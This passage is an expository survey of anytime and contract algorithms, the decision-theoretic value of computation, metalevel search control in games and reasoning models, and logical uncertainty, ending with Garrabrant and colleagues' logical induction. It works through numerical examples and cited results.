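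Suppose two objects, A and B, are in view. A reaches the end of the belt after three seconds and B after six. The table shows how much each additional second of analysis adds to the expected score.

| Object | 1st second | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 10 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 20 | 16 | 12 | 9 | 6 | 3 |

Dean and Boddy's algorithm starts from the last deadline and works backwards. Once A has gone, the robot can only think about B, so B gets the last three seconds, which add 48. For the first three seconds, the algorithm compares one second on A, which would add 30, with a fourth second on B, which would add 9, and chooses A. Another second on A would add 10, so A gets that too. A third would add only 4, so the remaining second goes to B and adds 9. The total is 97.

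A robot that chose the analysis with the largest expected gain at each moment would spend one second on A and the next two on B. It would end with 93 because it would analyse B, which it could have analysed later, until it was too late for further analysis of A to help.

Dean and Boddy show that the method can get arbitrarily close to the best schedule if time is divided into small enough slices. The result requires diminishing returns, meaning that each further second on an object adds no more than the one before. It also assumes that switching between objects has no overhead, that the scores add up, and that computing the schedule takes negligible time.

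The problem is harder when one algorithm uses another's result. Suppose a robot builds a map and then plans a route on it. The map is right with probability 0.6 after one second, 0.8 after two, 0.9 after three and 0.95 after four. On a correct map, the planner finds a safe route with probability 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 or 0.75 after the same times, and on a wrong map it never does. The planner thus needs a profile conditional on the quality of its input. If the robot has five seconds, the best division is two for the map and three for the route, which succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Four seconds on the map and one on the route would give a probability of only 0.38.

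*Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (Zilberstein, 1996) surveys the problems of controlling systems built from anytime algorithms. Computation time can be divided among many modules in a huge number of ways. However, Russell and Subramanian report a result by Zilberstein and Russell that if the modules form a tree and each has a limited number of inputs, the time needed to find the best division grows only in proportion to the size of the system.

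The robot's mapping and planning algorithms are each anytime algorithms, but running one after the other does not produce an anytime algorithm. If someone interrupts the robot after two of its five seconds, it has a good map but no route. The robot has to know the total time in advance to divide it properly between mapping and planning.

### From contract algorithms to interruptible ones

A contract algorithm must be given its running time in advance, and it may produce nothing useful if stopped earlier. Many papers use "anytime" for contract algorithms too, and call algorithms that can be stopped at any time "interruptible". *Contract Scheduling With Predictions* (2020) notes that contract algorithms are often easier to write and maintain, so it is useful to be able to convert them into interruptible ones. *Composing Real-Time Systems* (Russell and Zilberstein, 1991) gives a way to do this.

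Run the contract algorithm for 1 second, then start it again with 2 seconds, then 4, then 8, and so on. At an interruption, return the result of the longest run that has finished. The run of 2ᵏ seconds finishes at

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ᵏ = 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1

and the next run finishes at 2ᵏ⁺² − 1. If the interruption comes between these two moments, at time t, then t < 2ᵏ⁺² − 1 < 4 · 2ᵏ. So the longest finished run took more than t/4 seconds.

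If the interruption comes at 30 seconds, the runs of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds have finished, but the 16-second run, which started at 15 seconds, still needs one more second. The best available answer therefore comes from the 8-second run. An agent that knew the deadline could have used all 30 seconds on one run, which is 30/8 = 3.75 times as long. This ratio, measured just before a run finishes, gets closer to 4 with each later run but never reaches it.

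The agent can also make up the loss with a faster machine. A machine four times as fast does as much computing in 30 seconds as the old one did in 120. In that time it finishes the run that took 32 seconds on the old machine, which is longer than the well-informed agent's 30. *Further Connections Between Contract-Scheduling and Ray-Searching Problems* (2015) explains the factor of four, the "acceleration ratio", in this way.

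Doubling is the best choice. If each run is r times as long as the one before, the ratio approaches r²/(r − 1) in the worst case. That is 4.5 for both r = 1.5 and r = 3, and it is lowest, at 4, for r = 2. Irregular schedules don't help either. Let Sₖ be the time when run k finishes, so that run k takes Sₖ − Sₖ₋₁. Just before run k+1 finishes, the longest completed run is run k, so a schedule with a ratio of α must satisfy

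Sₖ₊₁ ≤ α(Sₖ − Sₖ₋₁)

for every k. Write rₖ for Sₖ₊₁/Sₖ, the factor by which the total time grows, and divide both sides by Sₖ:

rₖ ≤ α(1 − 1/rₖ₋₁)

If α is less than 4, the right-hand side is always smaller than rₖ₋₁, by at least 2√α − α. For α = 3.9, the growth factor would fall by at least about 0.05 with every run until it dropped below 1, and then a later run would have to finish before an earlier one.

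The guarantee does not cover the first second, when no run has finished. *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) points out that no schedule has a bounded ratio if the interruption can come arbitrarily early. An agent that has some idea of the deadline can do better than the guarantee. If it expects an interruption at about 30 seconds, it can start with a run of 2 seconds instead of 1. The runs of 2, 4, 8 and 16 seconds then finish at exactly 30, so the agent has an answer from a 16-second run instead of an 8-second one. If the guess is wrong, the factor of four still holds from the end of the first run. *Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms* (Zilberstein et al., 1999) works out the best sequences both with and without probabilities for the deadline.

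### Universal programs

Russell and Subramanian use the same construction in their theory of asymptotic bounded optimality, the looser standard they propose for large programs. Their exact definition is that a program l is worst-case asymptotically bounded optimal in a class of environments **E** on a machine M if and only if

there are k and n₀ such that, for every program l′ and every n > n₀, V\*(l, kM, n, **E**) ≥ V\*(l′, M, n, **E**)

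Here n measures how complex an environment is, V\* is the lowest value the program achieves in any environment of complexity n, and kM is the machine M made k times faster. The same k must work against every rival program at every complexity above n₀. Russell and Subramanian speed up the machine instead of giving the program more time because these programs control how long they run. They prove that the definition includes ordinary complexity theory as a special case. When only correct answers count, and earlier ones count for more, the programs that meet the standard are exactly those with the best running time up to a constant factor.

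A program may be asymptotically bounded optimal under one deadline but not under another. Russell and Subramanian call a program universal for a family of value functions if it is asymptotically bounded optimal for every function in the family. The functions in a family rank actions in the same way but differ in how delay affects value. To build a universal program, they run a series of programs in order, designed for fixed deadlines of ε, 2ε, 4ε and so on, where ε is shorter than any useful computation. The jth program must be asymptotically bounded optimal for its own deadline, with a speed-up of kⱼ. On a machine faster by a factor of at least 4 · max kⱼ, in sufficiently complex environments, the result is at every moment at least as good as that of any program designed for a particular value function in the family.

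In their example, three rules take 2, 5 and 7 seconds, and the deadlines are 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds. No rule finishes within 1 second, the 2-second rule is best for deadlines of 2 and 4 seconds, and the 7-second rule is best for 8. So the universal program runs the 2-second rule twice and then the 7-second rule. On a machine four times as fast, it has an answer of quality 0.2 after 0.5 seconds and an answer of quality 0.7 after 2.75 seconds. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment up to 10 seconds, its expected quality is 0.55, compared with 0.25 for the best program on the original machine. Most of the gain comes from the faster machine, on which the best list of rules would have an expected quality of 0.58.

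The universal program also needs a rule for when to stop. If a signal marks the deadline, the program stops at the signal. If each second carries a fixed penalty, someone must specify the quality at which it should stop, which resembles Simon's "good enough".

In the mail-sorting simulation, a universal program on a machine four times as fast was more accurate and sorted more letters than the best program on the original machine, for every pattern of arrivals. But a designer who knows the pattern has little reason to buy a faster machine instead of using that knowledge. The universal program is more useful when the designer doesn't know the deadlines in advance.

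### Where the scheme breaks down

Using these algorithms well depends on profiles that predict their behaviour. In *Knowledge-Based Anytime Computation*, Mouaddib and Zilberstein report that earlier attempts to build anytime algorithms from stored expert knowledge produced results that did not improve predictably with time, and that without a profile it is hard to take advantage of being able to stop at any moment. A profile also becomes unreliable when the problems change. For example, a route planner's profile measured on small towns may greatly overestimate its performance on a large city.

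More computation can also make the answer worse. Dean and Boddy consider a robot that collects sensor readings once and then reasons from them about a later event. The longer it reasons, the older its data become, so it has to balance thinking time against the freshness of the readings. Even when the data stay valid, a later answer may be worse than an earlier one. An agent can avoid this by keeping its best answer so far, but only if it can measure the quality of its answers.

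Some problems have no useful partial answer. Knowing three of the four digits of a combination, for example, doesn't open a lock. Dean and Boddy call this case "one-shot improvement". The answer is worth nothing until a certain moment and doesn't improve after it. The scheduling rule above fails here because the first seconds of such a task add nothing, so a scheduler following the rule would never start it. Deciding which tasks to finish is then harder, because the scheduler has to consider combinations of whole tasks.

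### Reasoning models cut short

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a reasoning model writes a long trace of intermediate steps before it answers. Anyone can stop the trace at any token and ask for an answer. This raises the question of whether reasoning models behave like anytime algorithms on a problem that doesn't change while they reason.

*Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data* (2026) uses the usual test, in which experimenters cut each reasoning trace at a series of checkpoints and have the model answer from the part before the cut. *LLM Complexity* (2026) uses one 16,000-token trace for each problem and cuts it at budgets from 1,000 tokens upwards. Using the same trace keeps random differences between traces from affecting the comparison between budgets. But the experimenters prompt the model to continue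 if its trace is too short, so the results at larger budgets may reflect reasoning that the model would not have done by itself.

*Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) tests models at 32 budgets, every 250 tokens up to 8,000. It reports the accuracy at 8,000 tokens and the average over all 32 budgets, which it calls anytime accuracy. A model that found every answer, but only in the last 250 tokens, would have a final accuracy of 100 per cent and an anytime accuracy of about 3 per cent. Final accuracy alone therefore cannot show whether a model is useful when interrupted. The paper trains models to do well across the budgets and reports that this improved both measures.

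In that training, the model writes its trace without being told where it will be cut off, like an interruptible algorithm. *Avoiding Overthinking and Underthinking* (2026) also averages the reward over budgets, but the model's trace there depends on both the budget and the question, as in a contract algorithm. In both, the probability distribution over budgets corresponds to Russell and Subramanian's random deadline. A model that performs well only when it is given its budget could still handle unexpected interruptions by using the doubling schedule, with up to four times as many tokens.

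An average over many questions can look like a smooth performance profile even if no single question has one. Suppose a model solves each of a hundred mathematics problems at a different point in its trace. Its average accuracy will rise steadily, even though each answer goes from wrong to right in a single step. The average can also hide answers that become wrong as the trace gets longer. If ten answers change from wrong to right between 4,000 and 8,000 tokens while six change from right to wrong, accuracy on the hundred problems still rises by four points.

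Whether a model can keep its answer from getting worse as it reasons longer depends on the task. *Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data* scores travel plans and similar tasks by the share of constraints that a plan satisfies. If the constraints are explicit, a program can check every draft and keep the best, so a longer trace never leads to a worse plan. A mathematics question usually has no such check unless the model writes a formal proof, and the model may replace a correct answer with a wrong one without any sign of the error.

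Cutting a reasoning trace short can save a lot of time. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) compares full reasoning with a method it calls Jev across 35 model-benchmark pairs. With a budget of 1,500 tokens, it estimates an average of 16.5 seconds per question for Jev and 72.6 seconds for the full run. Jev's average is 23 per cent of the full run's, but the average of the 35 separate ratios is 31 per cent, because the slowest runs shrink the most. The estimates are based on trace length and generation speed, and leave out some delays, such as the wait for the first token.

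Saving 56 seconds is worthwhile if the loss of accuracy does less harm than the delay would. For example, if each second of waiting is as bad as losing a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy, the shorter run is better as long as it loses less than 5.6 points.

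## Deciding when to stop thinking

A performance profile predicts how much an answer will improve with more time, but a better answer helps an agent only if it leads to a better action. Suppose a chess player estimates that one move wins 90 per cent of the time and that no other move wins more than 50 per cent. After ten more minutes of analysis, she has a more accurate estimate for the first move, 86 per cent, but she still plays it.

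Under I. J. Good's type II rationality, an agent keeps thinking only while the expected improvement in its decision exceeds the cost of deliberation. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) traces the idea to 1968, when Good suggested controlling a chess program's search this way. In the same year, J. E. Matheson independently applied information value theory to computation. That theory determines how much a decision maker should pay to learn a fact before choosing.

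A fact that takes no resources to learn is always worth having, because at worst the agent acts as it would have without it. Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* describes this rule as Bayesian lore that some people call Good's principle. If learning the fact does take resources, the agent has to balance them against the quality of its choice.

### The value of a computation

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the idea into a formula in their book *Do the Right Thing* (1991). Liu (1999), a summary of the book's third chapter, gives the main steps. Let α be the action the agent would take now, and S a computation, such as analysing one move for a second. After S, the agent would take action α_S, which may still be α. The value of S is the utility of taking α_S after the computation minus the utility of taking α at once.

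Delay usually makes an action less valuable. Write U(A) for the utility of taking action A immediately and U(A) − C(A, S) for the utility of taking it after S. Russell and Wefald assume that the loss C depends only on how long S takes, and they write it as TC(|S|), the time cost. The value of the computation is then

V(S) = E[U(α_S) − U(α)] − TC(|S|)

where E stands for the average over the results the agent thinks S might have. If the computation leaves the choice unchanged, the difference in brackets is zero. So a computation has a positive value only if it might change the action, and only if the expected gain from changing it exceeds the time cost. The agent keeps carrying out the computation with the highest value until none has a positive value, and then it acts. All this assumes that an agent can be unsure what a calculation will show, although the answer already follows from what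 it knows.

Suppose a player estimates move A at 0.50 and move B at 0.45. She expects one second of analysis to change her estimate of B to either 0.65 or 0.25, with equal chance. The average is still 0.45, because if she expected the estimate to rise, she should have raised it already. After the analysis, she will play B if its estimate is 0.65 and A, still worth 0.50, if B's estimate is 0.25. The expected value of her best move is therefore (0.65 + 0.50)/2 = 0.575, a gain of 0.075 over playing A now. If using a second lowers her expected value by 0.05, she should do the analysis, for a net gain of 0.025, but if it lowers it by 0.10, she should play A at once, because the analysis would leave her 0.025 worse off.

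She can also use the formula to choose what to think about. A second spent analysing A might change its estimated value to 0.60 or 0.40. She would play A if the estimate rose and switch to B, at 0.45, if it fell, for an average of 0.525. The gain is only 0.025, so she should analyse B first if both take equally long. Analysing a third move has no value if nothing she could discover would raise its estimate above 0.50, even if it is the move she knows least about.

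### Searching a game tree

Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, tested the theory on the board game Othello. Programs for such games usually look a fixed number of moves ahead and use a technique called alpha-beta to skip lines of play that cannot affect the choice. Russell and Wefald's program, MGSS\*, instead chose each step of its search by estimated value. It soundly beat an alpha-beta program that scored positions in the same way, and it examined significantly fewer positions.

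*Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (Russell, 2013, dating from around 1990) gives figures for MGSS2, an improved version of MGSS\*. MGSS\* evaluated every possible reply in a position at once, while MGSS2 evaluates one at a time and so has to estimate a move's value after seeing only some of the replies. The worst result so far is an upper limit on that value, since an unexamined reply may be worse. If the worst so far is 0.30 and the one remaining reply is equally likely to have any value between 0 and 1, the move's expected value is 0.255. MGSS2 stops examining a line as soon as nothing left in it could change the choice of move.

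| Opponent | Wins for MGSS2 | Wins for alpha-beta | Positions examined by MGSS2 | Positions examined by alpha-beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha-beta, 2 moves deep | 8 | 8 | 9,280 | 44,866 |
| Alpha-beta, 6 moves deep | 6 | 2 | 76,371 | 4,640,323 |

Against the deeper search, MGSS2 examined about one-sixtieth as many positions as its opponent. Russell had adjusted its time cost until it played at least as well as alpha-beta, so the saving in positions is the main result. The score of 6–2 is weak evidence that MGSS2 was stronger, because a program of equal strength would win at least six games out of eight about one time in seven. The saving in time was presumably smaller than sixtyfold, because MGSS2 also had to calculate the value of its search steps, using a formula that Russell concedes is not easy to evaluate during a game.

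### Why looking one step ahead fails

MGSS\* values each computation as if it were the last one before the move. Russell and Wefald call this the single-step assumption and show that it does not hold in general. It fails when no single computation can change the choice but several together can.

Suppose the same two moves are at 0.50 and 0.45, but each second of analysis moves B by only 0.04 up or down. After one second, B is at 0.49 or 0.41, so the player prefers A either way. The single-step value of the analysis is therefore zero minus its cost, and she stops. Two seconds of analysis would put B at 0.53 with probability 1/4, at 0.45 with probability 1/2 and at 0.37 with probability 1/4. In the first case she would switch to B and gain 0.03, so the expected gain from two seconds is 0.03/4 = 0.0075.

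*Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) gives a more practical example of the same thing. An emergency manager runs slow weather simulations to decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado. Evacuating a city costs 1, and leaving people in a city that the tornado hits costs 20. Each city starts with a 10 per cent chance of serious damage, so staying has an expected cost of 2 and the manager would evacuate. In the paper's model, one simulation that shows no serious damage lowers the chance to 5 per cent. Staying then has an expected cost of 1, the same as evacuating, so the manager gains nothing. Two such results lower the chance to 3.3 per cent and the expected cost to 0.67. They occur with probability 0.855, so running two simulations has an expected gain of about 0.29.

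One remedy is to value a block of computations as if it were a single computation, though committing to the whole block sometimes wastes half of it. The chess player would compare two seconds of analysis with none, and would analyse if each second cost less than 0.00375. But if B falls to 0.41 in the first second, one more second can't bring it above 0.50, so she should stop. If she decides again after the first second, she uses 1.5 seconds on average, and the analysis is worthwhile up to a cost of 0.005 per second. At a cost of 0.004 per second, the fixed block loses 0.0005, while the flexible plan gains 0.0015.

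### Thinking as a decision process

To find the best flexible plan, Hay and colleagues treat thinking itself as a Markov decision process. In this metalevel process, a state is the list of results the agent has obtained so far, and an action is either another computation or the decision to stop. Each computation has a reward of −c, its cost. Stopping has a reward equal to the highest expected utility of any real action, given the results. A policy that stops after N computations therefore has the value

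E[maxᵢ μᵢ − cN]

where μᵢ is the agent's estimate of action i when it stops. The value of a computation now includes the later computations it makes possible. In the example, the first second of analysis is worth something because it may bring B to 0.49, from where another second can change the choice.

Hay and colleagues prove that if an agent that looks one step ahead would go on thinking, so would the best agent. The one-step agent can stop too early, but they also prove that if it would stop now and in every state it could reach by further thinking, the best agent stops too. The chess player's case does not meet this condition at a cost of 0.004, because the one-step rule stops with B at 0.45 but would continue with B at 0.49, where another second has an expected gain of 0.015.

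The best agent's average number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by c, the cost of one computation. The value of perfect information is the amount by which it would raise the expected utility of the agent's decision. If that value is 0.10 and a computation costs 0.005, the best agent carries out at most 20 computations on average.

An individual run can still last longer than any fixed limit. Suppose one action succeeds half the time, while another succeeds either one time in three or two times in three, with equal probability. The agent can simulate the uncertain action and count successes and failures. If each simulation reduces the agent's reward by 0.005, the best policy is to continue until the two counts differ by two. This takes 3.6 simulations on average, but each pair of simulations has a 4/9 chance of leaving the counts level again, so about three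 runs in ten thousand continue past 20 simulations.

In simpler cases, Hay and colleagues find a fixed limit on the number of simulations. If one action has a known success rate and the other's is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, the best policy never runs more than 1/(4c) − 3 simulations, where c is the cost of each simulation. When c is 0.01, the limit is 22.

Hay and colleagues show that an agent cannot always find the best computation by scoring each one separately, because the best choice can depend on the value of an option that none of the computations examines. Suppose action 1 is worth either −1.5 or 1.5, action 2 is worth either 0.25 or 1.75, the two values are equally likely in each case, and checking either action costs 0.2. If the agent also has an option with a known value of 0, it should check action 1. Checking action 2 would not change its decision, because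 it would choose action 2 even if that were worth only 0.25. If the known option is worth 1, the agent should check action 2.

Solving the whole metalevel process usually takes too much computation, so Hay and colleagues propose a "blinkered" policy. It evaluates any number of further computations, but only about one action at a time. It is never worse than looking one step ahead. In tests with 25 actions, it did better than every alternative they tried.

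### Monte Carlo search in Go

Programs for the board game Go often use Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates a move's value by playing many partly random games from it and averaging the results. UCT, a widely used version, chooses which move to try next by a rule designed for slot machines, where a gambler loses real money on every bad pull. Hay and colleagues object that a simulated loss does no more harm than a simulated win. UCT is therefore too reluctant to investigate moves that look poor, and it has no rule for when to stop.

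They modified Pachi, a strong Go program, and tested it on a 9 × 9 board. At the current position, their version chose which move to simulate using an upper bound on the value of a block of further simulations. Deeper in the tree, it still used UCT. It stopped when the estimated value of another simulation fell below a threshold, and saved the unused simulations for later moves. In each test, it played 1,000 games against a UCT version that was not Pachi's strongest configuration. With 10,000 simulations per move, it won 64 per cent of them, far more than chance would explain. Its advantage was largest at intermediate numbers of simulations. With too few, stopping early led to poor moves, and with many, the saved simulations added little to later moves.

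The theory covers only part of this program. *A Stochastic Process Model of Classical Search* (2015) points out that the metalevel process applies only at the root of a search tree, where the agent chooses its real move. Further down, simulations improve estimates that other estimates depend on, and Hay and colleagues leave that case open.

### Learning which computations to choose

Callaway and colleagues developed Bayesian metalevel policy search (BMPS), a method that lets a program learn how to choose computations. The gain from thinking lies between the gain from a single further computation and the gain from perfect information, both of which are easier to calculate. BMPS estimates the value of a computation as a weighted mixture of these two gains and the gain from perfect information about only the relevant facts, minus a weighted computational cost. It tries different weights on practice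 problems and keeps those that give the best results.

In a task where the program only had to decide when to stop, the weights depended on the cost per computation. At a cost of 0.1, the one-step gain alone predicted the true value exactly. At a cost of 0.001, perfect information had the larger weight. So looking one step ahead is adequate when the cost is high, but it underestimates the value of further thinking when the cost is low.

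The table gives average scores for two harder tasks, after subtracting the penalty for thinking. In one, the program chose among two to five options. In the other, it planned a sequence of moves, and the score is per move.

| Policy | Choosing an option | Planning a sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.660 | not computed for long sequences |
| BMPS | 0.654 | 0.392 |
| Blinkered | 0.656 | 0.368 |
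| One step ahead | 0.60 | 0.307 |
| Think as long as allowed | 0.20 | −1.740 |

BMPS is useful mainly in planning, where each discovery affects several possible plans and the blinkered policy loses its advantage. All these tasks are small, and the program has an exact model of its own computations, which Callaway and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. In the tornado scenario, they also counted the time BMPS takes to choose each simulation. It took a few milliseconds, while each simulation took at least 15 minutes. BMPS also made better evacuation decisions than a policy that spread the simulations evenly over the cities.

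### Language models

A reasoning model also has to decide when to stop. *MetaCtrl* (2026) describes overthinking, or continuing to reason for little gain, as a failure to weigh the expected benefit of more computation against its cost. It uses a controller outside the model to reassess this tradeoff during reasoning. *Meta-R1* (2025) uses a simpler rule based on Simon's satisficing. It sets a budget of reasoning steps according to the problem's difficulty and forces an answer when the budget runs out.

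Results in *Meta-R1* for a 14-billion-parameter model show why it is difficult to choose a fixed rule for when to stop. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, an earlier method called DEER, which ends the reasoning early, cut the average length from 2,129 tokens to 982, and accuracy fell from 94.2 to 93.3 per cent. On the harder MATH500, it cut the length from 3,844 tokens to 2,753, and accuracy fell from 93.5 to 91.4 per cent. It saved about 1,100 tokens both times. If saving 100 tokens is worth a tenth of a point of accuracy, stopping early is worthwhile on GSM8K, where the tokens saved are worth 1.1 points and the loss is 0.9, but not on MATH500, where the loss is 2.1.

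On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, DEER used fewer tokens and accuracy rose from 64.4 to 70.0 per cent. The difference is less than two problems, so it may be chance. If it is real, the extra reasoning lowered accuracy as well as using more tokens. Good's principle rules this out for an agent that makes proper use of what it learns, but a reasoning model can abandon a correct answer.

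Models also have to divide their computation among questions. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (2026) reports that reasoning models fail to ration it. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) cites a finding by Fan and colleagues that when models divide one token budget among several questions, they respond only weakly to how many points each question carries. By Russell and Wefald's formula, the response should be strong, because a token that raises the chance of a right answer by a given amount is worth ten times as much on a question that carries ten times as many points.

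*When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* cites Hammar and colleagues, who treat a model's revision of its own answers as a stopping problem and find a threshold that does not depend on how many rounds remain. The paper itself studies a costly step that gives the learner a new family of hypotheses, which it can use in every later decision. A formula based only on the next action would undervalue such a step.

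*Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) makes the choice of what to compute next an explicit part of an agent. Across four benchmarks and three frontier models, the agent did better than its rivals in every matched comparison at the main budget settings. It also used more of its budget than they did, so some of the improvement may come from more computation rather than better choices about what to compute.

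### When delay costs some actions more than others

Russell and Wefald's formula subtracts the same time cost whichever action the agent finally takes. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz makes a similar assumption in his analysis of an agent who can go left or right at once, or calculate first. In the cases he considers, calculating makes the outcome of each action worse in one respect and otherwise leaves it unchanged. He sets aside worlds in which the agent is richly rewarded for going left after calculating and punished for going left without calculating. Hay and colleagues call their fixed cost per computation a simplification.

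The assumption fails when the options expire at different times. Suppose a driver values the next exit at 0.50 and staying on the motorway at 0.45. A second of thought would move her estimate for staying to 0.65 or 0.25, as in the chess example, but she passes the exit in that second. She then has to stay whatever she has learned, for an average value of 0.45, which is 0.05 less than if she had taken the exit without thinking. If the motorway had closed ahead of her instead and the exit had remained available, she would have taken the exit and got 0.50, the same as without thinking. The delay is one second in both cases, so no single time cost per second fits both.

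Delay sometimes reduces the value of better actions more than that of worse ones. In Horvitz's intensive care example, waiting multiplies the value of a decision by a factor that falls over time. If the factor falls to 0.9, an option worth 0.65 loses 0.065, and one worth 0.50 loses 0.05. In timed chess, losing a minute does more harm if the player chooses a complicated sacrifice than if she exchanges pieces into a simple ending, because she will need the minute more after the sacrifice. Similarly, when the Go program uses a sample now, it gives up the value that sample would have had at a later move, which depends on the move it makes now. Hay and colleagues doubted that anyone could estimate this value accurately, and they used a fixed value that they found by experiment.

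The metalevel process does not need the assumption if its state includes the time. The reward for stopping is then the value of the best action at that moment, with no separate penalty for delay. But the agent now needs the value of every action at every later moment, which requires a model of how the world will change while it thinks.

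## Uncertainty about the result of a calculation

Russell and Wefald's formula for the value of a computation averages over the results that the agent thinks the computation might have. An ideal Bayesian is an agent whose beliefs obey the laws of probability and who revises them by conditioning on evidence. Those laws give every logical and mathematical truth probability 1, so an ideal Bayesian is already certain what a calculation on known inputs will return, and the formula has only one result to average over. The assumption that an agent is certain of all such truths is called logical omniscience.

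The assumption follows from the law that if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) applies this law to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, every statement implies it, including "1 + 1 = 2", so a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

Garrabrant and colleagues ask the reader to imagine a computer whose program is known but whose output is not. If the input depends on a coin toss that nobody saw, only an observation can help, but if the program computes whether a distant digit of π is even, thinking is enough. Bayes' theorem covers learning about the coin but not about the digit.

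### Why thinking is worth nothing to an ideal Bayesian

Suppose someone offers a player 10 points for saying correctly whether N = 2⁶⁷ − 1 is prime, and nothing for a wrong answer. She could run a test S before she answers. For an ideal Bayesian in her place, the value of the test follows in three lines:

1. The test's result r follows from arithmetic, so P(r) = 1 before the test runs.
2. Conditioning on something with probability 1 changes no belief, so the best action after the test is the best action now: α_S = α.
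3. Therefore V(S) = E[U(α_S) − U(α)] − TC(|S|) = 0 − TC(|S|).

The test therefore has no value if it takes no time, and negative value if it does take time. N is 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287, so the ideal Bayesian says "not prime" at once. The player can't do the same without doing the calculation, which is worthless according to the theory.

Hacking's *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (1967) addresses the same difficulty. Someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit to comply fully with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize.

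### Probabilities that change with thought

I. J. Good proposed letting probabilities change through thinking alone, and called such estimates evolving and later dynamic probabilities. If the player goes only by the size of N, she should put the chance that it is prime at about 1 in 46, the proportion of primes among numbers of that size. Then she divides N by every prime up to 1,000 and finds no factor. Most composite numbers have a factor in that range, so her estimate rises to about 27 per cent. When she has tried every prime up to a million without finding a factor, it reaches 53 per cent. She now thinks N is probably prime. Her reasoning is sound, but N is composite, and she has not yet reached its smallest factor, which is close to 194 million.

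With dynamic probabilities, an agent can be unsure of any result it hasn't worked out. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that these probabilities cannot obey the standard axioms, because making beliefs satisfy the axioms takes computation. It objects that Halpern and Pass, among others, use ordinary probabilities for the outputs of unfinished computations. The proposal also adds no computation of its own, since it doesn't include a method for estimating the probabilities. Number theory provides them for primes, but for most calculations the player would have little basis for an estimate.

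Hacking relaxed the axioms so that an agent has to respect only the implications it has recognised. The player may therefore treat the question about N as open until she finds a factor or learns of a proof.

The change affects the Dutch book argument, the usual argument for the laws of probability. A Dutch book is a set of bets that the agent considers individually fair but that together lose money whatever happens. A bookie who knew the factors of N could sell the player a bet on its being prime and be certain to win. By Hacking's weaker standard, this doesn't make the player irrational, because she couldn't see the sure loss from what she knew.

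But the weaker standard doesn't tell her what to believe in the meantime. She could satisfy it by giving N either a 1 per cent or a 90 per cent chance of being prime. Garrabrant and colleagues make this objection to all proposals that only loosen the rule until someone proves the implication. Hacking's standard is also a condition on beliefs, not an algorithm, so it has no running time to measure.

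*Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (Elga and Rayo, 2021) develops a decision theory for agents who can be uncertain about the result of a calculation. The theory represents an agent's state of mind by several sets of probabilities, each for a different kind of choice, and "obvious" logical facts can become available as the agent's attention shifts. Someone who can't say whether N is prime may become quite certain that it isn't once she sees two factors and multiplies them.

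### A market in mathematical claims

Garrabrant and colleagues propose a rule for assigning probabilities to sentences in a formal language before there is a proof. They treat a sentence's probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true, so a reasoner who gives a sentence a probability of 30 per cent must buy and sell its shares at 30 cents. Each day, a deductive process adds more theorems to a list of those proved so far.

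The traders in this market are computer programs. On day n, a trader receives all the prices so far and computes its orders in time that may grow only polynomially with n. It exploits the market if its possible losses are bounded but its possible gains are not, considering every assignment of true and false consistent with the theorems published so far. The prices form a logical inductor if no such trader exploits them.

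If the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents, a trader could buy one share a day and, once the deductive process had published the theorem, gain 50 cents a day forever. If a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high, gaining 20 cents each time. A logical inductor's prices can't be exploited in this way, so every price settles down. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the final prices obey the laws of probability, with theorems at $1 and refutable sentences at $0.

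Their more interesting theorems concern what happens before then. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2 but takes longer to run as its input n grows. Mathematicians may have no general proof of the pattern and have to run the program to check each case. For large n, a logical inductor still gives the nth case a probability close to 1 by day n, however long the program would take. The same holds for any sequence of theorems that a program can write down in polynomial time. Primality is an easy case because it can be tested in polynomial time. Given a list whose nth number has n digits, a trader could test each number and bet on the result, so for large n the prices must be nearly right by day n.

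When no trader can find a pattern in a sequence of claims, a logical inductor's prices settle on the frequency with which those claims are true. If the traders cannot predict remote digits of π, for example, the inductor assigns a probability of about 10 per cent to the claim that such a digit is a 7.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists by constructing one. On day n, their algorithm combines n traders into one, with limits on what each can lose. It then searches by brute force for prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, so its gains over all days add up to less than a dollar. The search always ends, but Garrabrant and colleagues don't give a figure for its running time, which depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and prices.

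*Logical Induction* shows that no program can compute, for every theorem, the day after which its price will stay above 99 cents, because such a program could be used to decide which sentences are provable. *ARCHES* adds that the theory gives no estimate of how much computation a task needs.

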